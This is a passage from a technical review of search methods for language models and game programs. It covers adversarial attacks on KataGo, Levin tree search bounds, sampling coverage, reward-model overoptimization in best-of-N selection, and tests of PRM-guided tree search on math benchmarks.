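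The first defense, begun in December 2022, added ring positions to KataGo's training. The original adversary soon lost nearly every game. Wang and colleagues then trained it further, and it began winning again, taking 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a variant of the same attack. *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research institute FAR.AI, gives the figures for the December 2023 network. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in that network, which gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot recover the loss. This "gift attack" won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well against deeper search.

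Tseng and colleagues next alternated attack and defense for nine rounds. With enough search, each new version of KataGo beat the adversaries it had trained against more than 95% of the time. The last adversary took about a quarter as much computation to train as the defended program, but it still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Changing the type of network didn't help either, so the network type was not the cause of the weakness.

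More search nearly stopped one attack. A new adversary trained against the nine-round version won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Defenders can't rely on this, though, because the other adversaries' attacks still work against far larger search budgets, and defenders don't know in advance which kind of attack they will face.

Go is a favorable case for the defender because the rules are fixed, a computer applies them without error, and the opponent can only place a stone on one of 361 points or pass. But an agent that uses a language model to score web pages or messages faces opponents who can write anything.

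## Levin tree search: a bound on effort set by the model's own probabilities

Unlike AlphaZero-style search, whose guarantees depend on the largest error in the scores, Levin tree search uses no scores. It chooses where to explore using the probabilities that the proposal function gives to actions. If those probabilities favor a solution, the search provably reaches it within a modest number of node expansions. Language models seem well suited to this method because they assign a probability to everything they write, but the theorem assumes a complete list of actions at every node, and a language model supplies only the few it samples.

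### Depth divided by probability

Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues designed the algorithm for problems with a single agent, predictable actions and no reward before the goal (*Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, 2018). MCTS gets little guidance in such problems because every simulation returns zero until one succeeds. They adapted an idea Leonid Levin published in 1973 for searching through computer programs.

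Let d(n) be the depth of a node n, the number of actions from the root to n. Let π(n) be its path probability, the product of the probabilities that the proposal function gives those actions. Levin tree search always expands the open node with the smallest d(n)/π(n).

In the earlier example with the puzzle 4, 7, 8, 8, the made-up probabilities for the first step were 0.5 for 7 − 4 = 3, 0.3 for 8 + 8 = 16 and 0.2 for 8 ÷ 8 = 1. Dividing each step's depth of 1 by its probability gives 2, 3.3 and 5. The search tries the lowest ratio first, so it starts with 7 − 4 = 3, which is a dead end. It continues from 7 − 4 = 3 before trying 8 ÷ 8 = 1 only if the model gives some next step a probability above 0.8, because at 0.8 the ratio is 2/(0.5 × 0.8) = 5, the same as for 8 ÷ 8 = 1. If, after 8 ÷ 8 = 1, the model gives 0.5 to 7 − 1 = 6 and then 0.9 to 4 × 6 = 24, this solution has a path probability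 of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09 and a ratio of 3/0.09, or about 33.

The search needs depth as well as probability to rank nodes. Suppose the root has two actions with probability 0.5 each, and one of them leads into an endless chain with a single action at each node. Every node on the chain has a path probability of 0.5, so a search that always expanded the most probable node would follow the chain forever and miss a solution with path probability 0.25 under the other action. Including depth gives each successive node on the chain a lower priority.

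### Why the bound holds

By the theorem, the search expands at most 1 + d(n\*)/π(n\*) nodes by the time it reaches a solution node n\*. This holds for every solution in the tree, so the solution with the smallest d(n\*)/π(n\*) gives the tightest bound. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2023) give a compact proof in *Levin Tree Search with Context Models*.

A child is deeper than its parent and at most as probable, so the cost never falls along a path. The search therefore expands nodes in order of cost, and everything it has expanded on reaching n\* costs at most c = d(n\*)/π(n\*). These nodes form a tree. Each of them except the root lies on the path to at least one of the tree's leaves, and the path to a leaf n contains d(n) nodes besides the root. The number of expansions N therefore satisfies

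$$N\;\le\;1+\sum_{\text{leaves } n} d(n)\;\le\;1+c\sum_{\text{leaves } n}\pi(n)\;\le\;1+c$$

The second inequality holds because d(n)/π(n) is at most c for every leaf, so d(n) ≤ c·π(n). The third holds because each node divides its probability among its children, so the leaves' probabilities add up to at most 1. In 2018, Orseau and colleagues counted the root as a step and got a bound of (d + 1)/π. For a three-step solution with a probability of 1%, that bound is 400 expansions, while the newer one is 301.

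The following table shows d/π when the proposal function gives every action on the solution path the same probability.

| Probability per step | Depth 10 | Depth 20 | Depth 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,240 | 21 million | 5.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| 0.7 | 354 | 25,100 | 2.8 billion |
| 0.9 | 29 | 165 | 9,700 |
| 0.99 | 11 | 24 | 83 |

The bound still grows exponentially with depth, but the model's accuracy determines how fast. If a goal test recognizes the reward of 1, even a probability of 0.5 at each step gives a bound of 21 million node expansions for the D-chain of depth 20. The AlphaZero rule needs more than 10¹⁰⁷ simulations on the same chain.

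The bound is somewhat loose because it counts nodes near the root once for every leaf below them. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) avoids this double counting with a different cost, the sum of 1/π over all nodes on the path. At depth 10, this lowers the bound from 10,240 to 2,047 in one case and from 29 to about 20 in the other. If every node has two actions, 2,047 is exactly the number of nodes in the tree.

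The bound also depends on only one solution, even when there are many. In their 2018 paper, Orseau and colleagues compared it with drawing complete attempts from the proposal function until one succeeds. If attempts stop at depth D, drawing them takes at most D/π⁺ expansions on average, where π⁺ is the total probability of all solutions within that depth. With 100 solutions at depth 10, each with a probability of 0.001, Levin tree search has a bound of 10,000 expansions, but drawing attempts takes at most 100 on average. Language models may often spread probability over many solutions like this, since they can word the same step in many ways and each wording gets only part of the probability.

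### The lower bound, and how extra information helps

No search rule can do much better in the worst case with the same information. Orseau and Lelis (2021) prove this in *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees*, using a tree that splits at the root into several long chains. They pause an arbitrary algorithm once it has entered every chain, and divide the depth it has reached in each chain by that chain's probability. They then place the only solution two nodes further along the chain where this ratio is smallest. The depth in each chain is at least the smallest ratio times that chain's probability, and the probabilities add up to 1, so the algorithm has already expanded at least as many nodes as the smallest ratio. The worst case is therefore close to d/π for every algorithm.

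An algorithm can escape this limit only if it has more information. Orseau and Lelis multiply the cost of each node by a factor η(n) ≥ 1, which should be large where a value function sees little hope. Their algorithm, PHS (Policy-guided Heuristic Search), has the bound

$$N\;\le\;\frac{d(n^*)+1}{\pi(n^*)}\;\eta^{+}(n^*)\sum_{\text{leaves } n}\frac{\pi(n)}{\eta^{+}(n)}$$

where η⁺ is η, raised where necessary so that the cost never falls along a path. If η is 1 on the solution path and infinite everywhere else, the search expands only the 11 nodes on a path of depth 10. If η is instead 10 on the solution path and 1 elsewhere, the bound can be ten times higher than without a value function. A wrong score then wastes effort but doesn't lose the solution, as long as η is finite there. An infinite η amounts to pruning.

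Rerooting uses hints about intermediate progress. It starts a new Levin search below every node and divides the effort among these searches according to weights. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis illustrate it with a binary tree of depth 100 that has one solution, where 1,000 nodes at depth 50 carry a clue and one of them leads to the solution. Plain Levin tree search needs at least 2⁹⁹ (about 6 × 10²⁹) expansions in the worst case. Rerooting at the clues needs about 2 × 10¹⁸, because it multiplies probabilities only from one clue to the next. The advantage disappears if misleading clues are too common, but suitable weights keep the loss to a logarithmic factor.

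The first tests of learned weights gave mixed results. In *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, Tuero, Buro and colleagues (2026) allowed 512,000 expansions per problem. In the puzzle game BoulderDash, plain Levin tree search solved 10 of 100 problems, while the best rerooting version solved all 100 with about 92 expansions each. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, both solved every problem, and the best rerooting version took 1,736 expansions, compared with 1,914 for plain Levin tree search. Each method trained its networks on problems its own search had solved, so the large difference in BoulderDash partly reflects better training.

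### Running the search on sampled thoughts

*Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) adapts Levin tree search to language models. Each action is a thought, a short piece of text whose probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model computes these probabilities as it generates the text, so the search needs no extra calls to score thoughts. At each node, the search samples a few thoughts (three in the experiments) and removes duplicates.

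The original theorem does not hold when thoughts are sampled, because its proof relies on the search reaching every node whose score is no higher than the target's. If the model never draws a thought, that thought and everything below it are missing from the tree. In the puzzle, 8 ÷ 8 = 1 has a probability of 0.2, so three draws miss it 51% of the time. The search then cannot find the solution below it, which the original bound guarantees within 34 expansions.

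Proposition 1 of the paper replaces the full tree with the sampled one. If T is the sampled tree and H′ the set of finished answers in it, the number of expansions before the first finished answer satisfies

$$N(T,H')\;\le\;\min_{s\in H'}\frac{d(s)}{\pi(s)}$$

The old proof still works, because the probabilities of the sampled leaves also add up to at most 1. If each expansion generates at most b thoughts, the total number of generated thoughts is at most b times this bound. Pendurkar and Sharon advise against rescaling the sampled probabilities to add up to 1. Rescaling would give three equally unlikely thoughts a probability of one third each, making them look better than a thought whose original probability was 0.3.

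The new bound guarantees less than the old one, because a finished answer is any text that the model ends as an answer, right or wrong. The 2018 search checks each node with a goal test and continues until one passes, whereas this one returns the first finished answer it expands. If a model gives probability 0.9 to writing a wrong answer immediately, the bound is only 1.1 expansions. With a sound checker, the search could reject wrong answers and continue. The same proof would then bound the effort needed to reach the first correct answer in the sampled tree, but it would not guarantee that the tree contains one.

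### How temperature enters the bound

A language model gives a token with raw score ℓ a probability proportional to e^(ℓ/τ), so raising the temperature τ spreads probability more evenly across the options. Suppose that each of ten steps depends on one token with two options, and that the right option has a probability of 0.9 at τ = 1. Raising τ to 2 lowers that probability to 0.75 and increases d/π from 29 to 178, while lowering τ to 0.5 reduces d/π to 11. If the right option instead has a probability of only 0.1 at τ = 1, raising τ to 2 reduces d/π from 100 billion to about 10 million.

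Pendurkar and Sharon analyze the favorable case, in which every token on the solution path has a raw score above the model's average. The bound then rises with temperature, as in the first example. Their theorem also states a maximum rate for this rise, but the formula mistakenly uses a minimum for the right token's advantage over the average where it would need a maximum. Their definition allows this minimum to be zero, in which case the formula would imply that the bound cannot rise. They recommend the result only as general guidance for choosing a temperature.

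To test the effect of temperature, they sampled thoughts at 0.8 throughout and varied only the temperature in the cost formula. This changes the order of exploration but not the model's chance of proposing a good thought at a given node. With a time limit of 20 seconds, the search solved 10.5% to 12% of four-step Blocksworld problems at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5. It solved about 8.5% at 0.01, which makes it commit early to the most probable path, and about 2% at 2.

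### Results with four small models

The main experiments compare Levin tree search with a guided depth-first search, which follows the best-rated thought and backtracks only at a dead end. Blocksworld problems require rearranging stacks of blocks and are grouped by the number of steps they need. PrOntoQA requires a complete logical proof, and the sorting task requires ordering five numbers by swapping pairs. All four models are small by current standards, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each cell shows the accuracy of Levin tree search, then that of depth-first search.

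| Task | Llama 3.2, 1B | Llama 3.2, 3B | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen 2, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 2 steps | 8.9% / 8.9% | 15.5% / 11.1% | 33.3% / 20.0% | 31.1% / 26.7% |
| Blocksworld, 4 steps | 2.4% / 2.4% | 14.3% / 9.5% | 28.6% / 19.0% | 11.9% / 10.7% |
| Blocksworld, 8 steps | 0% / 0% | 1.3% / 0% | 10.6% / 4.6% | 2.6% / 2.6% |
| Blocksworld, 12 steps | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 6.5% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
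| Sorting | 5% / 2% | 20% / 15% | 47% / 47% | 26% / 22% |
| PrOntoQA | 18.6% / 15.6% | 27.8% / 18.8% | 70.4% / 49.0% | 21.6% / 12.8% |

The budget counts generated thoughts. In Blocksworld and PrOntoQA, each thought counts twice for depth-first search, which makes an extra model call to judge it. For this table, Pendurkar and Sharon set the budget for each task and model just high enough for depth-first search to finish an answer on every problem. Budgets can be very small. For example, with the 3B model, accuracy on two-step Blocksworld stopped rising at 15 thoughts. They left MCTS out of the table because it takes a lot of compute.

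Levin tree search does at least as well in every cell, but the accuracies are mostly low. Depth-first search always finished within its budget, so all its failures were wrong answers. On two-step Blocksworld with the 8B model, it failed on 80% of the problems. Levin tree search still failed on two thirds of them, and Proposition 1 holds for those problems too. More search in the same tree would help only where the tree contains a correct answer.

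### The arithmetic of coverage

Whether the tree contains a correct answer depends on coverage. Suppose a problem has one solution path, and each sampled thought has a probability p of staying on it. With k independent samples per step, the probability that at least one stays on the path is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.3 and k = 5, this is 0.83 for one step, but over ten steps it falls to 0.83¹⁰, or about 0.16.

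| Samples per node | Solution in the tree after 10 steps, p = 0.3 | Same, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0006% | almost never |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.0002% |
| 5 | 16% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 75% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 99% | 27% |
| 50 | almost always | 95% |

Drawing more samples works well if p isn't tiny. For a 95% chance that the tree contains a ten-step solution, the search needs 15 samples per node at p = 0.3, about 50 at p = 0.1, and 525 at p = 0.01. Finding the solution in the tree can still take many expansions. With a probability of 0.3 per step, the bound d/π is 1.7 million expansions, or 25 million thoughts at 15 per node. With 0.9 per step, three samples per node give a 99% chance that the tree contains the solution, and the bound is 86 thoughts.

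The calculation is pessimistic for problems with many solutions, where a step succeeds if the samples include any good action. It is too optimistic if p varies between problems. Suppose p is 0.6 on half of the problems and 0 on the other half, where the model never proposes the right step. The average is still 0.3, but no number of samples solves more than half of the problems.

A different prompt or sampling method may help in such cases. Sharon describes methods that penalize wording from earlier thoughts, put the legal moves into the prompt, or discard invalid thoughts after checking them with a simulator. Asking the model to list several different steps in one reply also avoids duplicates, but the probability of each step then depends on the steps listed before it, so Pendurkar and Sharon could not use such lists with Levin tree search. If a program can list all legal moves, the agent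 can restore the original theorem by having the model assign a probability to each move instead of sampling.

### Going back for more candidates

Their search samples thoughts at each node once. An agent that can return to a node and sample again may need far fewer samples. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) shows this with a chain of n steps, each of which succeeds with probability p and otherwise leads to a dead end. An agent that resamples each step until it succeeds needs n/p samples on average, which is about 33 for ten steps with p = 0.3. An agent that starts over after each failure completes the chain with probability pⁿ per attempt, so it needs about 170,000 attempts on average.

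The 33 draws are far fewer than the 1.7 million expansions in the bound for Levin tree search at the same probabilities. The difference comes from a strong assumption that the agent can tell immediately whether a draw has brought it closer to the goal. Azarmehr and colleagues prove that if the agent knows exactly how much effort remains, the best strategy never needs to go back more than one step. Independent random errors in this knowledge are tolerable, but even small errors chosen by an adversary can rule out any efficient algorithm. On the Game of 24, their method solved 81% of games with about 15,300 tokens each, while Tree of Thoughts solved 74% with 19,200.

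In other systems, the search determines when to draw again. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) presents AB-MCTS, which chooses between generating a new answer and refining an existing one. *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that adds one child at a time and allows at most W nodes at each depth. In the basic version, this limits the tree's size to W times the maximum depth, plus the number of finished answers. Once a level is full, the search can no longer expand any node above it. If none of the W nodes at that level leads to a solution, the search can no longer find one, so the method has a firm bound on effort but isn't complete.

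In their tests with Qwen3-14B, this search averaged 45.7% on four math, logic and programming benchmarks, using about 30,000 tokens per problem. Best-of-N reached 38.8% with 36,000 tokens, AB-MCTS 40.5% with 54,000, and ordinary MCTS 41.2% with 115,000. Limiting the width thus worked well on average, even though it gives up completeness.

### Theory for actions that must be sampled

Since the 1990s, statisticians have studied the choice between new and known options as the infinitely many-armed bandit, in which a gambler can play a slot machine again or draw a new one from an unlimited supply. *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits* (2015) explains that the difficulty depends on how often a new machine is close to the best. *Bandits with many optimal arms* (2021) gives a lower bound of order log(T)/(p\*Δ) on the regret after T plays, where p\* is the share of best machines and Δ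 is the gap between them and the rest. Here p\* corresponds to coverage. A coverage of 1% makes the problem about as hard as finding the one best machine among 100.

For a finite list of options, *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms* (2026) finds that if A of the K options are best, the smallest possible worst-case regret is proportional to (K − A)/√(KA) times √T, up to logarithmic factors. If we treat the 22 first steps for 4, 7, 8, 8 as slot machines, (K − A)/√(KA) is about 1.1 with the eight good steps that actually exist, and would be about 4.5 if there were only one.

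Progressive widening applies the same idea inside a tree. It limits a node's number of children according to its visits. If the limit is the square root of the visits, a node can have 10 children after 100 visits and 100 after 10,000. *Continuous Upper Confidence Trees with Polynomial Exploration* (Auger, Couëtoux and Teytaud, 2013) proved that a version of MCTS with progressive widening converges even with infinitely many actions. The proof requires the sampler to have at least some fixed probability of producing an action within any given distance of the best. A language model gives every token some probability, but many systems cut off the unlikely ones. Pendurkar and Sharon sampled only from the 50 most probable tokens, so an action that needed any other token could not appear.

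The convergence rate that Auger and colleagues proved is extremely slow. After n simulations, the chosen action's distance from the best is at most of the order of n^(−1/(10D)) for a tree of depth D. At depth 10, halving this bound takes 2¹⁰⁰ times as many simulations. The method also doesn't help a model generate better actions because, as *POLY-HOOT* observes, progressive widening mainly governs when to sample a new action, not how.

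Practical systems may also stop widening at a fixed limit. *VisInteract* (2026), which uses a language model to turn questions into charts, lets the number of children grow with the visits up to a hard cap. A cap saves effort but removes the guarantee of convergence to the best action. With a cap of five and p = 0.3, the chance that the tree contains a ten-step solution stays at 16% however long the search runs.

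## Mathematical reasoning guided by learned scores: when more search lowers accuracy

Levin tree search does not use scores, but most language model searches for mathematical solutions rely on them. A trained model rates partial or finished solutions, and the search concentrates on those with the highest ratings. A search for high scores also finds solutions that the model has overrated, and in several experiments accuracy fell as the search grew.

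### What picking the highest score does to its error

Suppose N candidate solutions are equally good, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The candidate with the highest score is then the one with the most positive error. Its score is too high by 1.54σ on average if N is 10, and by 2.51σ if N is 100. If the true value is 0.6 and σ is 0.1, the highest score would average about 0.75 among ten candidates and 0.85 among a hundred. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

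A tree search keeps the highest-scoring candidates at every level, so it can accumulate more of this error. With 100 scores to use on a ten-step solution, best-of-10 writes ten complete solutions, averages the ten step scores of each, and keeps the solution with the highest average. Averaging ten independent errors shrinks their standard deviation to 0.32σ, so the winner's average is too high by 1.54 × 0.32σ, or 0.49σ. A step-by-step search with the same 100 scores proposes ten candidates for each step and keeps the one with the highest score. Each step it keeps is overrated by 1.54σ on average, so the whole solution is too, which is about three times the error of best-of-10.

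MCTS averages the results below a node instead of taking the highest, which reduces the effect. But it visits high-scoring branches more often, so their results make up most of the average. The bounds in the convergence theorems already account for this because they use the largest error in any situation.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

An inflated score does no harm by itself. If the candidates are equally good, it doesn't matter which one wins. If they differ in quality, more candidates help as long as the errors follow the same normal distribution for good and bad candidates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that a fixed share of any increase in score then reflects better true quality. That share is the variance of true quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error. If the two variances are equal,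 the share is half, and the winner's true quality averages 1.09 standard deviations above the mean with ten candidates and 1.77 with a hundred.

More candidates do harm if the scores are most wrong at the very top. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and one answer in 1,000 is wrong in a way that fools the scoring model. The scoring model gives 1 to these misleading answers, 0.99 to correct ones and 0 to all others. Best-of-N then succeeds if the sample contains a correct answer and no misleading one:

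| Answers drawn (N) | 1 | 8 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of returning a correct answer | 60% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Gao and colleagues observed a rise and fall like this in practice. They worked with reward models, which are trained to score answers as people would. Human judgments are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and used these to choose among up to 60,000 answers. As the number of answers n grew, the large model's score for the chosen answer first rose and then fell. The gain over a single answer followed the curve

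$$R = d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d^2=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

where d measures how far the selection has moved away from the model's ordinary answers, and α and β depend on the smaller reward model. The formula, chosen from data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models allowed larger gains. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that distance. Since d² grows only with the logarithm of n, the decline is slow. If the peak is at n = 1,000, it takes about 50 billion answers to lose the whole gain.

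A fall in quality is not inevitable, although Khalaf and colleagues call it that. According to their theorem, the true quality of the best-of-n answer either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once, so it may rise throughout. They state the theorem for any bounded measure of quality, but it does not hold that generally. Suppose the lowest 50% of scores belong to wrong answers, the next 49% to right ones, the next 0.99% to wrong ones, and the top 0.01% to right ones. The chance that the best-of-n answer is right then rises above 90% by n = 6, drops below 10% by n = 1,000, and approaches 100% as n grows further. The theorem does hold if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises.

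A single peak is useful because a developer can find it by comparing scores with true quality on a sample of answers. Khalaf and colleagues also tested a softer selection method, which picks an answer at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked, instead of always taking the highest. In a synthetic test where the scores were misleading only for the top 5% of answers, the tuned soft version got about 10% more true reward than best-of-n when choosing among about 50 or more answers.

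### A bound for best-of-N

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved how the number of answers and the quality of the scores interact. Let ε² be the average squared error of the scores over answers drawn from the model, with all scores between 0 and 1. Once N is large enough, the loss compared with a better way of answering is at most of the order of

$$\frac{C\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N\,\varepsilon^2}$$

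C measures how rarely the model produces the better answers. If each answer is either right or wrong and the model is compared with one that always answers correctly, C can be as low as one divided by the model's probability of a correct answer, or 1.67 in the example above.

As N grows, the first term shrinks because the sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows because best-of-N returns any particular answer at most N times as often as the model writes it, so the average squared error of the selected answers can be up to N times ε². In the example, ε² is about 0.001, and the second term is 0.09 for 8 answers, 0.32 for 100 and 1 for 1,000. Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the loss grows at this rate, up to logarithmic factors. The best N depends on C and ε, which a user rarely knows for a given question.

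Unlike the convergence theorems for MCTS, this bound uses an average error, which developers can estimate on a sample of answers. But an average over ordinary answers understates the error that arises during search, and the bound includes the factor N to account for the difference.

Huang and colleagues also designed an alternative that limits how much selection can raise the probability of any answer. With this limit, drawing more answers cannot push performance below a guaranteed level. They compared it with best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using answers from the small model Phi-3-Mini and scores from four reward models. The table shows the change in accuracy from drawing a single answer.

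| Reward model | Parameters | Best of 8,192 answers | Limited selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Best-of-N did worse than no selection only with the weakest reward model. With the two strongest, the limit made no clear difference, even though Huang and colleagues had tuned it for each case.

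Training data also limits how much selection a reward model can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the true quality of answers as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. If a reward model has learned from M comparisons between answers, the gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where K is the same measure of distance as d² above, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the data limit by about 38% for p = 1 and by about 80% for p = 0.01. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges and up to 300,000 comparisons, the square root of the logarithm of M described the gains well. So a search can improve its scores indefinitely while the quality that these scores are able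 to identify has long stopped rising.

### Three tests of search on math problems

A process reward model (PRM) scores the individual steps of a solution, so it can guide a search before any solution is finished. Best-of-N, by contrast, uses PRM scores only to choose among complete solutions. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested whether guiding the search improves accuracy on 23 sets of math problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct proposed the steps, and a PRM of the same size and family scored them.

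| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| At least one of eight solutions is correct | 79.8% |
| Best-of-8, by the score of the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search, width 4, by cumulative score | 71.9% |
| Best of 6 candidates at each step | 71.6% |
| Majority vote among eight solutions | 71.4% |
| Adaptive number of candidates at each step | 71.4% |
| Best of 20 candidates at each step | 71.2% |
| MCTS | 71.2% |
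| Best-first search | 46.0% |

Beam search and MCTS did not differ significantly from best-of-8, but they generated considerably more tokens. Best-first search did far worse. It stops at the first solution it completes, so it has no other solutions to choose from.

The adaptive method has its own guarantee. It treats each step as a "Pandora's box" problem, in which someone pays to open boxes and may keep one prize. If the distribution of scores is known (Cinquin and colleagues had to estimate it), the provably best way to find a high score is to keep opening boxes as long as the expected improvement exceeds the cost of opening another. Yet the method was no more accurate than taking the best of six candidates. Raising that number to 20 did not help either, so a lack of high-scoring steps did not limit accuracy.

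Cinquin and colleagues then measured how closely the scores tracked the correctness of the final answer. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps before the end. It was also lower on problems unlike those in the PRM's training data. A tree search makes its first choices early in the solution, where the scores are least reliable, and these choices affect every step that follows. The MCTS in this test avoided the problem because it used only the scores of finished solutions, so its result provides little evidence about whether scores of intermediate steps can guide MCTS.

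Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with drawing independent solutions, and varied the size of the search. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath. The beam search kept b partial solutions and proposed eight continuations for each. Its scores came from either a PRM or an outcome value model, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in a correct answer. The researchers counted a problem as solved if any of the b finished solutions was correct.

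With one finished solution, PRM-guided search solved over 20 percentage points more of the GSM8K problems than independent sampling. With 16 it was behind, and with 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On the harder competition problems of the MATH collection, independent sampling overtook the search guided by the outcome value model at only four solutions, and led by about 20 points at 32. For DeepSeekMath, the gap grew with difficulty:

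| Advantage of search over independent sampling, in percentage points | Easiest MATH problems | Hardest MATH problems | Hardest problems, absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model, 1 solution | +11.6 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Outcome value model, 32 solutions | −3.1 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| PRM, 1 solution | +8.5 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| PRM, 32 solutions | −11.6 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues took the partial solutions from searches guided by the outcome value model and had the language model complete each one several times. They called a partial solution valid if any completion reached the correct answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the language model had proposed valid continuations at every step, but the scores had led the search to drop all of them at some step.

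The comparison favors independent sampling in one respect. Sampling produces more varied solutions, so one of 32 is more likely to be correct, but a user who wants a single answer still has to identify the correct one. Without a sound checker, that again requires scores. Search also mostly improved, though more slowly than sampling. It failed to improve, and in some cases got worse, only when Yu and colleagues held b at eight and increased the number of proposed continuations.

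Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, did find that accuracy declined with more search for MCTS. They trained Llama2-7B to solve GSM8K problems and the Game of 24, and trained a value function on the model's own solutions. They compared AlphaZero's search rule with their own version, ReSCALE. The small, medium and large budgets were up to 2,000, 8,000 and 18,000 tokens per problem for GSM8K, and up to 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 for the Game of 24.

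| Task and search rule | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, AlphaZero | 56.0% | 56.7% | 53.6% |
| GSM8K, ReSCALE | 55.1% | 57.9% | 58.4% |
| Game of 24, AlphaZero | 74.4% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Game of 24, ReSCALE | 71.6% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

Each figure is an average over several settings for the width, depth and number of simulations. The drop of 3.1 points on GSM8K is several times the typical spread between settings. The drop on the Game of 24 is only slightly larger than the spread, so it may be chance. Best-of-32, which chose among its answers with the same value function, reached 53.4% on GSM8K and 54.1% on the Game of 24. Tree search had a large advantage over best-of-32 on the Game of 24, where a wrong first step makes a solution impossible unless the search goes back and changes it.

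### Gumbel sampling and Sequential Halving

Ugadiarov and colleagues attribute the weak results of tree search to the selection rule rather than to the scores, which Cinquin and colleagues blame. In the trees behind AlphaZero's wrong answers, they found that the search had used most of its simulations on a few actions. AlphaZero's rule favors the most visited action in its final choice, so an action that looked good early tends to win. Running more simulations made the imbalance worse. Their method, ReSCALE, changes how the search divides its simulations and makes its final choice, without changing the language model or the value function.

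Like Gumbel MuZero, it first uses Gumbel sampling to decide which actions to consider at the root. For each action with probability p, the search draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

$$f=\ln p+g,\qquad g=-\ln(-\ln u)$$

The action with the highest f is distributed exactly like one ordinary draw from the model, and the M actions with the highest f are distributed like M draws without replacement. In the earlier Game of 24 example, the good first step 8 ÷ 8 = 1 had a probability of 0.2, and the two dead ends had 0.5 and 0.3. Two ordinary draws include the good step 36% of the time, while two Gumbel draws include it 49% of the time.

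Gumbel sampling also underlies Gumbel MuZero's guarantee of doing no worse than the unaided proposal function. Among the M candidates, the search picks the action with the highest sum of f and a bonus that increases with the action's value. The default is the action with the highest f, which is an ordinary draw from the model. If the search picks a different action, that action has a lower f, so its bonus, and therefore its value, must be higher. The chosen action is therefore never worse than the default. If the values are wrong, the search is guaranteed only to pick an action that scores at least as high as the default.

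Sequential Halving then divides the simulations among the candidates. With eight candidates and a budget of 24 simulations, for example, it runs three rounds of eight. Each candidate gets one simulation in the first round, and the search drops the weaker half. The remaining four get two simulations each, and the last two get four each. UCB1 and the rules derived from it are designed to lose little reward during the search, so they soon concentrate on the candidate that looks best. In a tree of imagined solutions, only the final choice matters, and Sequential Halving uses most of its simulations to compare the strongest candidates.

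Karnin, Koren and Somekh, who introduced the method in 2013, proved that its chance of missing the best option falls exponentially with the budget. Their proof assumes that each option's results are independent and have a fixed average. If two candidates' results lie between 0 and 1 and their true averages differ by Δ, the probability that the worse one is ahead after m simulations of each is at most e^(−mΔ²). For Δ = 0.2, this bound is 2% after 100 simulations each, but 85% after four. The guarantee is therefore weak at the budgets common for language models. The assumptions of independence and a fixed average also fail inside a tree, for the same reasons as in the analysis of UCT.

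More importantly, the theorem is about finding the option with the highest average result. If the value function consistently overrates a mistaken step, more simulations make Sequential Halving more likely to choose that step, unless the search reaches finished solutions that correct the score.

Ugadiarov and colleagues removed each technique in turn and measured accuracy on GSM8K with 50 simulations. The full method reached 60.1% accuracy. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points without Gumbel noise and by 4.7 points when AlphaZero's rule replaced Sequential Halving at the root. The same value function produced the scores throughout, so the difference must come from how the search used them.

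### Are the scores or the selection rule to blame?

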